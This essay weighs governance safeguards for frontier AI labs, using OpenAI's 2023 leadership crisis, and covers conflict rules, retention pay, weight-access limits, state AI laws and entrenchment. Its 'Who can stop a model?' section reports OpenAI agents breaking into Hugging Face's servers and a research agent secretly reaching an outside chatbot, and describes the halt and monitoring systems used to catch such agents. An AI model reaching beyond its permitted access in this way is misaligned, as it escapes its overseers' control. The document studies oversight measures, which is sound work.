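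OpenAI applied conflict-of-interest rules before 2023, but not very strictly. Local News Matters reported that when the board considered a large energy contract with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest, both men disclosed the interest and did not vote. Zilis still had a bad feeling about the deal because Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale. A director who recuses himself does not vote, but his colleagues may still want to please him. The board also let Zilis stay after it learned of her relationship with Musk.

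Stricter conflict-of-interest rules can leave a board short of directors. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who had co-founded a competing AI company, left OpenAI's board in March 2023 because of possible conflicts. Zilis left at about the same time, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left that summer to run for president. OpenAI did not replace any of them before the crisis, so the board shrank from nine members to six. Four directors could then dismiss Altman, whereas a board of nine would have needed five. A lab that enforces strict conflict rules also needs replacements ready to join the board.

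The rules should also cover outsiders who advise on appointments. GeekWire reported that while Microsoft's executives were discussing candidates for OpenAI's new board, Scott offered to quit for six months and join it himself. He was "not really serious", but a lab could prevent such a move by requiring a year or two between a job at a major supplier and a seat on the board.

OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, and American antitrust law generally bars a person from serving as a director of two large competing corporations. The evidence that such rules help AI labs comes from a few episodes at OpenAI, and nobody has shown that a director's conflict of interest caused the 2023 crisis there.

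### More suppliers, and terms for investors

A lab that gets all its computing power from one company has to stop work if that company stops supplying it. With four equal suppliers, it would lose a quarter of its computing power if one stopped. OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft in 2023 but can now sell its products through any cloud provider, and Anthropic buys computing power from several companies.

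Adding suppliers does not always make a lab more independent, because several of Anthropic's suppliers also compete with it or own its shares. Engineers have to make the lab's models run well on different chips, which takes time away from other work. The lab may also have to store its model weights in more data centres, where more people might be able to steal them. No supplier is known to have cut off a frontier lab during a governance crisis, so the case for spreading suppliers is based on inference.

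Foreign investment review can limit what a foreign shareholder gets, but it usually does not cover ordinary loans. A lab can fill some of that gap with loan contracts that deny lenders technical information, a board seat, or the right to demand new terms when the chief executive changes. Lenders may charge more in return. An extra half percentage point on a $10 billion loan would cost $50 million a year. The lab should agree on these terms early, because it will have little power to insist on them once it needs emergency money.

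### Telling people what happened

The day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, safety or security. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. This was reassuring, but it also made the dismissal look unnecessary, because it ruled out the reasons that might have persuaded people to accept it and offered only a weak one.

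A prompt explanation can limit the loss of staff and customers and make forged announcements less believable. Stock market disclosure rules help only a little. A company listed in the United States generally has four business days to disclose that its chief executive has left, and it doesn't have to give a reason. If OpenAI had been listed in 2023, its deadline would have been Friday 24 November, two days after the crisis ended.

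A lab could publish a digital key in advance and have two directors sign important announcements with it, so that anyone could check a statement even if a hacker had taken over the company's social media accounts. But if the directors split into two groups and both could sign, staff would still not know whom to believe, because a signature only proves who signed a statement. The lab therefore needs to decide beforehand whose signatures count.

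The corporate hoaxes described earlier are moderate evidence for this safeguard, since Vinci's shares recovered most of their losses the same day, after the company denied a forged statement. It takes little to set up, but using it carries legal risk. A dismissed chief executive may sue for defamation, and a full explanation might identify employees who complained in confidence. If these risks prevent a full explanation, the board can at least announce who will investigate and when that person will report.

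### Paying people to stay

Retention terms give employees money or shares that they lose if they leave too soon. There is good evidence that these terms make executives less likely to leave. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studied companies that responded to a change in accounting rules by letting their chief executives own stock options earlier than planned. The share of chief executives who left voluntarily rose from 6% to 19%.

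Retention pay can discourage recruiters who want a few people, but it probably could not have stopped Microsoft's offer to all of OpenAI's employees. A lab in crisis can't easily match a very rich competitor, and OpenAI could hardly have promised its employees the $25 billion that Microsoft expected to spend on them. Researchers with offers from several labs are also harder to keep.

Badly designed terms can increase the exposure. If employees receive all their shares at once when the chief executive leaves, they have less reason to stay, and the directors have to weigh the risk of losing them before dismissing the chief executive. Paying employees who stay for a year after a change of leader, whoever the new leader is, avoids this problem.

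If AI labs promised not to hire one another's staff, they would risk breaking American antitrust law, which treats such agreements between competing employers much like price-fixing because they hold down pay. Courts can find them illegal without measuring the harm, and the Justice Department has said since 2016 that it may bring criminal charges. In 2010, six technology companies, including Apple and Google, settled a government case over agreements not to recruit from one another. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit that covered about 64,000 employees.

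AI researchers could claim far more. If an agreement cut the annual pay of 1,000 researchers by $1 million each, they would lose $1 billion in a year, and antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Concern about safety or foreign spies would be a poor defence, since the labs could protect their secrets without holding down pay.

The law is more flexible about a narrow promise not to recruit when it supports a genuine partnership. An investor that will meet a lab's researchers and see its plans might lawfully agree not to recruit those researchers for a limited time. But the promise has to be reasonably necessary for the partnership, and it is uncertain how far it can go in California, which strongly protects workers' freedom to change jobs.

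### Who can copy the weights?

The studies of insider theft suggest that a lab should watch downloads closely when many people are about to leave. It also helps to give few employees permanent access, because the security team then has fewer accounts to close if 150 people resign in a week. In August 2026 OpenAI reduced such "standing privileges" and improved its collection of security logs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

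Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to approve access to its model weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. As an illustration with invented figures, copying two terabytes of weights at 10 megabytes per second would take about 56 hours. That would normally give staff time to notice, but OpenAI's crisis lasted about twice as long, so somebody has to keep monitoring transfers throughout a dispute.

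A lab could also freeze changes to access as soon as a leadership dispute begins. The head of security and a director would both have to approve any exception. The freeze would slow some repairs to products that customers are using, since engineers need access to make them. It would also do little against the most capable states, which can probably get in anyway.

### Who can stop a model?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes in unusual detail the measures a lab uses to try to keep its models under control. OpenAI developed most of these measures after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. It did not design them for a leadership dispute, but they still matter in one because models keep running while people argue about who is in charge.

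OpenAI reviews a model and its safeguards before employees use it in their ordinary work, and again before the public can use it. During research, a system called Control Room can stop any job that runs a model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if Control Room itself fails. The system acts on the computers that run the models, according to an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), so it works even if the researcher in charge of a job did not include a way to stop it.

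Someone still has to decide to stop a job. On 20 September a research agent found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reported. The 35 seconds the switch takes is about 0.4% of that time, so the delay in deciding matters far more than the speed of the switch. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had said that the company expected teams to pause work if an alert was unresolved after 30 minutes. The decision could take even longer if staff did not know whose orders to follow.

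Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior employees recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Altman was a member of that committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. Later that year it became an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*.

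An independent committee is useful if the chief executive suddenly leaves, but less so if the directors are fighting one another, because its members are directors too. The framework also does not help much if two people claim to lead the company. OpenAI could reduce this problem by naming several posts whose holders can each order a halt, and requiring two of them to agree before work restarts.

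The company is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a model's risks. In a crisis, a new leader could read the argument for continuing a training run instead of relying on someone who had just resigned. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star", and the company was still writing its guidelines in September.

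These controls use a lot of computing power and can delay training. OpenAI says that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and the September incident halted training of its most capable models until 1 October. A group that controlled a halt system could also use it to stop its opponents' work during a dispute. A halt system mainly benefits the public and does little to stop competitors from hiring the lab's staff or winning its customers, though it might prevent an accident that would further hurt the lab's reputation.

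### What do the state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. They focus on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or an AI system that escapes its developer's control:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
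| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for staff who handle safety risks | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year for large developers |
| Report required when leadership is in dispute | No | No | None among its main duties |

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant partly to satisfy this law. If a lab's new leaders make a significant change to its framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This requirement is the closest the law comes to covering a leadership crisis, because new leaders who secretly weakened the lab's published safety rules would be breaking the law.

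The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) leaves a large gap in its definition of a critical incident. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death, bodily injury or some other catastrophic harm. If a foreign spy copied the weights during a boardroom fight, the lab might have no duty to report it. A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count as property damage either.

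The whistleblower rules in SB 53 are fairly strong for the people they cover. A lab may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. Directors and officers see the reports at least every quarter, except any that accuse them. But the rules protect only employees responsible for critical safety risks, and only if they report to certain managers, colleagues with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or federal authorities. Disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR are not protected. Coxon, who worked in pretraining, might not have qualified, although other California law protects employees more generally if they report illegal conduct. Luskin (2025), in *California's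 New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel but criticized the protections overall.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It omits the whistleblower protections and outside audits in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported. But it requires large developers to tell the state who owns them. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, privately held labs must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, while publicly traded companies must name only those who own at least 50%. A lab must update its statement if the information changes significantly.

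These rules track ownership better than control. Anthropic's trustees choose a majority of its board but own no stake, so replacing all of them would not change the list. The statement must also name three contacts for the regulator. If all three resigned in a revolt, the lab would probably have to file again, although that is not the rule's purpose. The regulator can ask for more information, so it could require labs to name the person in charge of model weights and a deputy.

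Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law creates confidential channels for employees who report safety concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), but the audits do not begin until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had a 72-hour deadline when it was awaiting the governor's signature (Particle News, *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*).

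An annual audit might help after a crisis, because the auditor would still be there even if the managers had changed, but it would not help much within five days. A duty to report leadership disputes would work faster, but it could make them worse. Someone would have to decide when a disagreement among directors had become a dispute, and a leaked report could alarm the staff before the directors had settled the dispute. Asking labs in advance who has authority over their weights seems less risky.

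### Who does the protection protect?

A defence against outsiders can also keep managers or directors in place when they should go. Special votes and poison pills do this most directly. Suppose a takeover by the wrong owner would cost a lab and the public $50 billion, and the chance of one is 2% a year. A complete defence would save $1 billion a year on average. But if it also prevented the removal of a bad chief executive, with a 3% chance each year of a $50 billion loss, it would cost $1.5 billion a year on average. Only the 3% has any basis in data, but the example shows why a lab should compare the risk from its own leaders with the risk from outsiders before it adopts such a defence.

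Evidence from ordinary companies does not settle this comparison. Studies have found mixed results on whether staggered boards hurt shareholders, and Airgas's shareholders gained by waiting. At a frontier lab, an entrenched leader's mistakes could also hurt people who own no shares.

Some safeguards protect the lab without protecting the person who runs it. A succession plan makes a chief executive easier to replace, which is probably one reason many companies lack such a plan. A rule that two people must approve access to model weights also restricts the chief executive. A lab that is really worried about outsiders should be willing to adopt these measures as well as those that make its leaders' positions more secure.

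Similarly, barring former employees from criticising a lab would deny competitors some useful complaints, but it would also silence people with good reason to warn the public. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about it, and OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements.

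Strict secrecy can also drive away researchers a lab wants to keep. Curi lists the freedom to post opinions online among the perks that top researchers enjoy. A competitor that allowed more openness could point to the lab's ban on speaking when recruiting its researchers.

A better rule would protect narrow kinds of information, such as weights, training methods and security weaknesses, and let employees describe risks to a few trusted outsiders. Any OpenAI employee can now propose that the company disclose a safety incident, 日本時事新聞 reported. If people disagree, the company's safety group decides. This offers some protection against an executive who wants to hide a problem, but it would be stronger if an outsider could review the decision. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had worked with outsiders, and the dispute over their dismissal would be easier to judge if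 the company had published clear rules first.

### Would any of this have changed November 2023?

Several safeguards would have made no difference, because nobody tried to buy OpenAI that weekend, and nobody is known to have stolen its weights or needed to halt a model. SB 53 would not have helped much either, because Sutskever's main complaint was that Altman lied and set executives against one another. Retention pay could not have matched Microsoft's offer.

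A better plan might have changed the result. If the directors had secured Murati's support and explained the decision more fully to staff, the employees might have split, and Microsoft's offer would have looked less safe to those who hesitated. The directors could also have waited until employees had sold some of their shares in the planned sale and had less money at risk. But Toner later said the directors had kept the decision secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop it. Each person they consulted made it more likely that he would find out. A board can avoid some of this risk by rehearsing every year, so that a rehearsal doesn't suggest it is about to dismiss anyone.

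The biggest change might have come if Microsoft had promised, in its investment agreement, not to hire OpenAI's staff as a group. The directors might have gained weeks while Altman looked for money elsewhere. But Microsoft might have refused to invest on those terms, and OpenAI's employees would have lost their best outside option without their consent. A court might also have refused to enforce the promise.

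These changes would mainly have helped the directors who wanted to dismiss Altman and the nonprofit whose authority they were defending. They would have hurt Altman, and probably employees and investors, at least financially. Whether the public would have been better off depends on whether he should have been dismissed. WilmerHale concluded that the board had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. The evidence released since then has not settled the question.

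WilmerHale also found that the directors had not made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to answer their concerns. An inquiry might have led to a better-supported dismissal, or to an agreement to keep him on under closer supervision. Either result could have left Microsoft and other outsiders with less influence. The main risk was that Altman would use the time to rally his supporters.

### How the safeguards compare

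In the table, strong evidence means the law or the voting arithmetic leaves little doubt that a safeguard works. Moderate evidence comes from studies or several cases at other companies, and weak evidence comes from only one or two relevant cases. An inferred benefit has no direct case supporting it.

| Safeguard | Gains it limits | Evidence | Main cost | Do frontier labs have it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
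| Successor and removal plan | Staff, customers | Moderate | Friction with the chief executive | Not publicly known |
| Conflict rules for directors | Control, secrets | Weak | Fewer eligible directors | OpenAI strengthened its policy in 2024 |
| Several suppliers | Control, customers | Inferred | Engineering work; more places to guard | Partly, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Limits on foreign investors' rights | Control, secrets | Weak | Less money, or dearer loans | Often for shares; unclear for loans |
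| Prompt explanation that people can verify | Staff, customers, reputation | Moderate | Legal risk | Listed labs have a basic duty to disclose |
| Retention pay | Staff | Moderate | Money; bad terms can entrench a leader | Yes |
| Tighter access to weights | Secrets | Moderate | Slower work | Yes, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Halt system and safety committee | Reputation | Weak | Computing power and delays | Yes, at OpenAI |
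| Protected channels for whistleblowers | Staff, reputation | Moderate | Some risk of leaks | Large labs must have one under SB 53 |
| Founder votes, trusts or nonprofit control | Control | Strong | Entrenchment | Yes, at all five leading labs |
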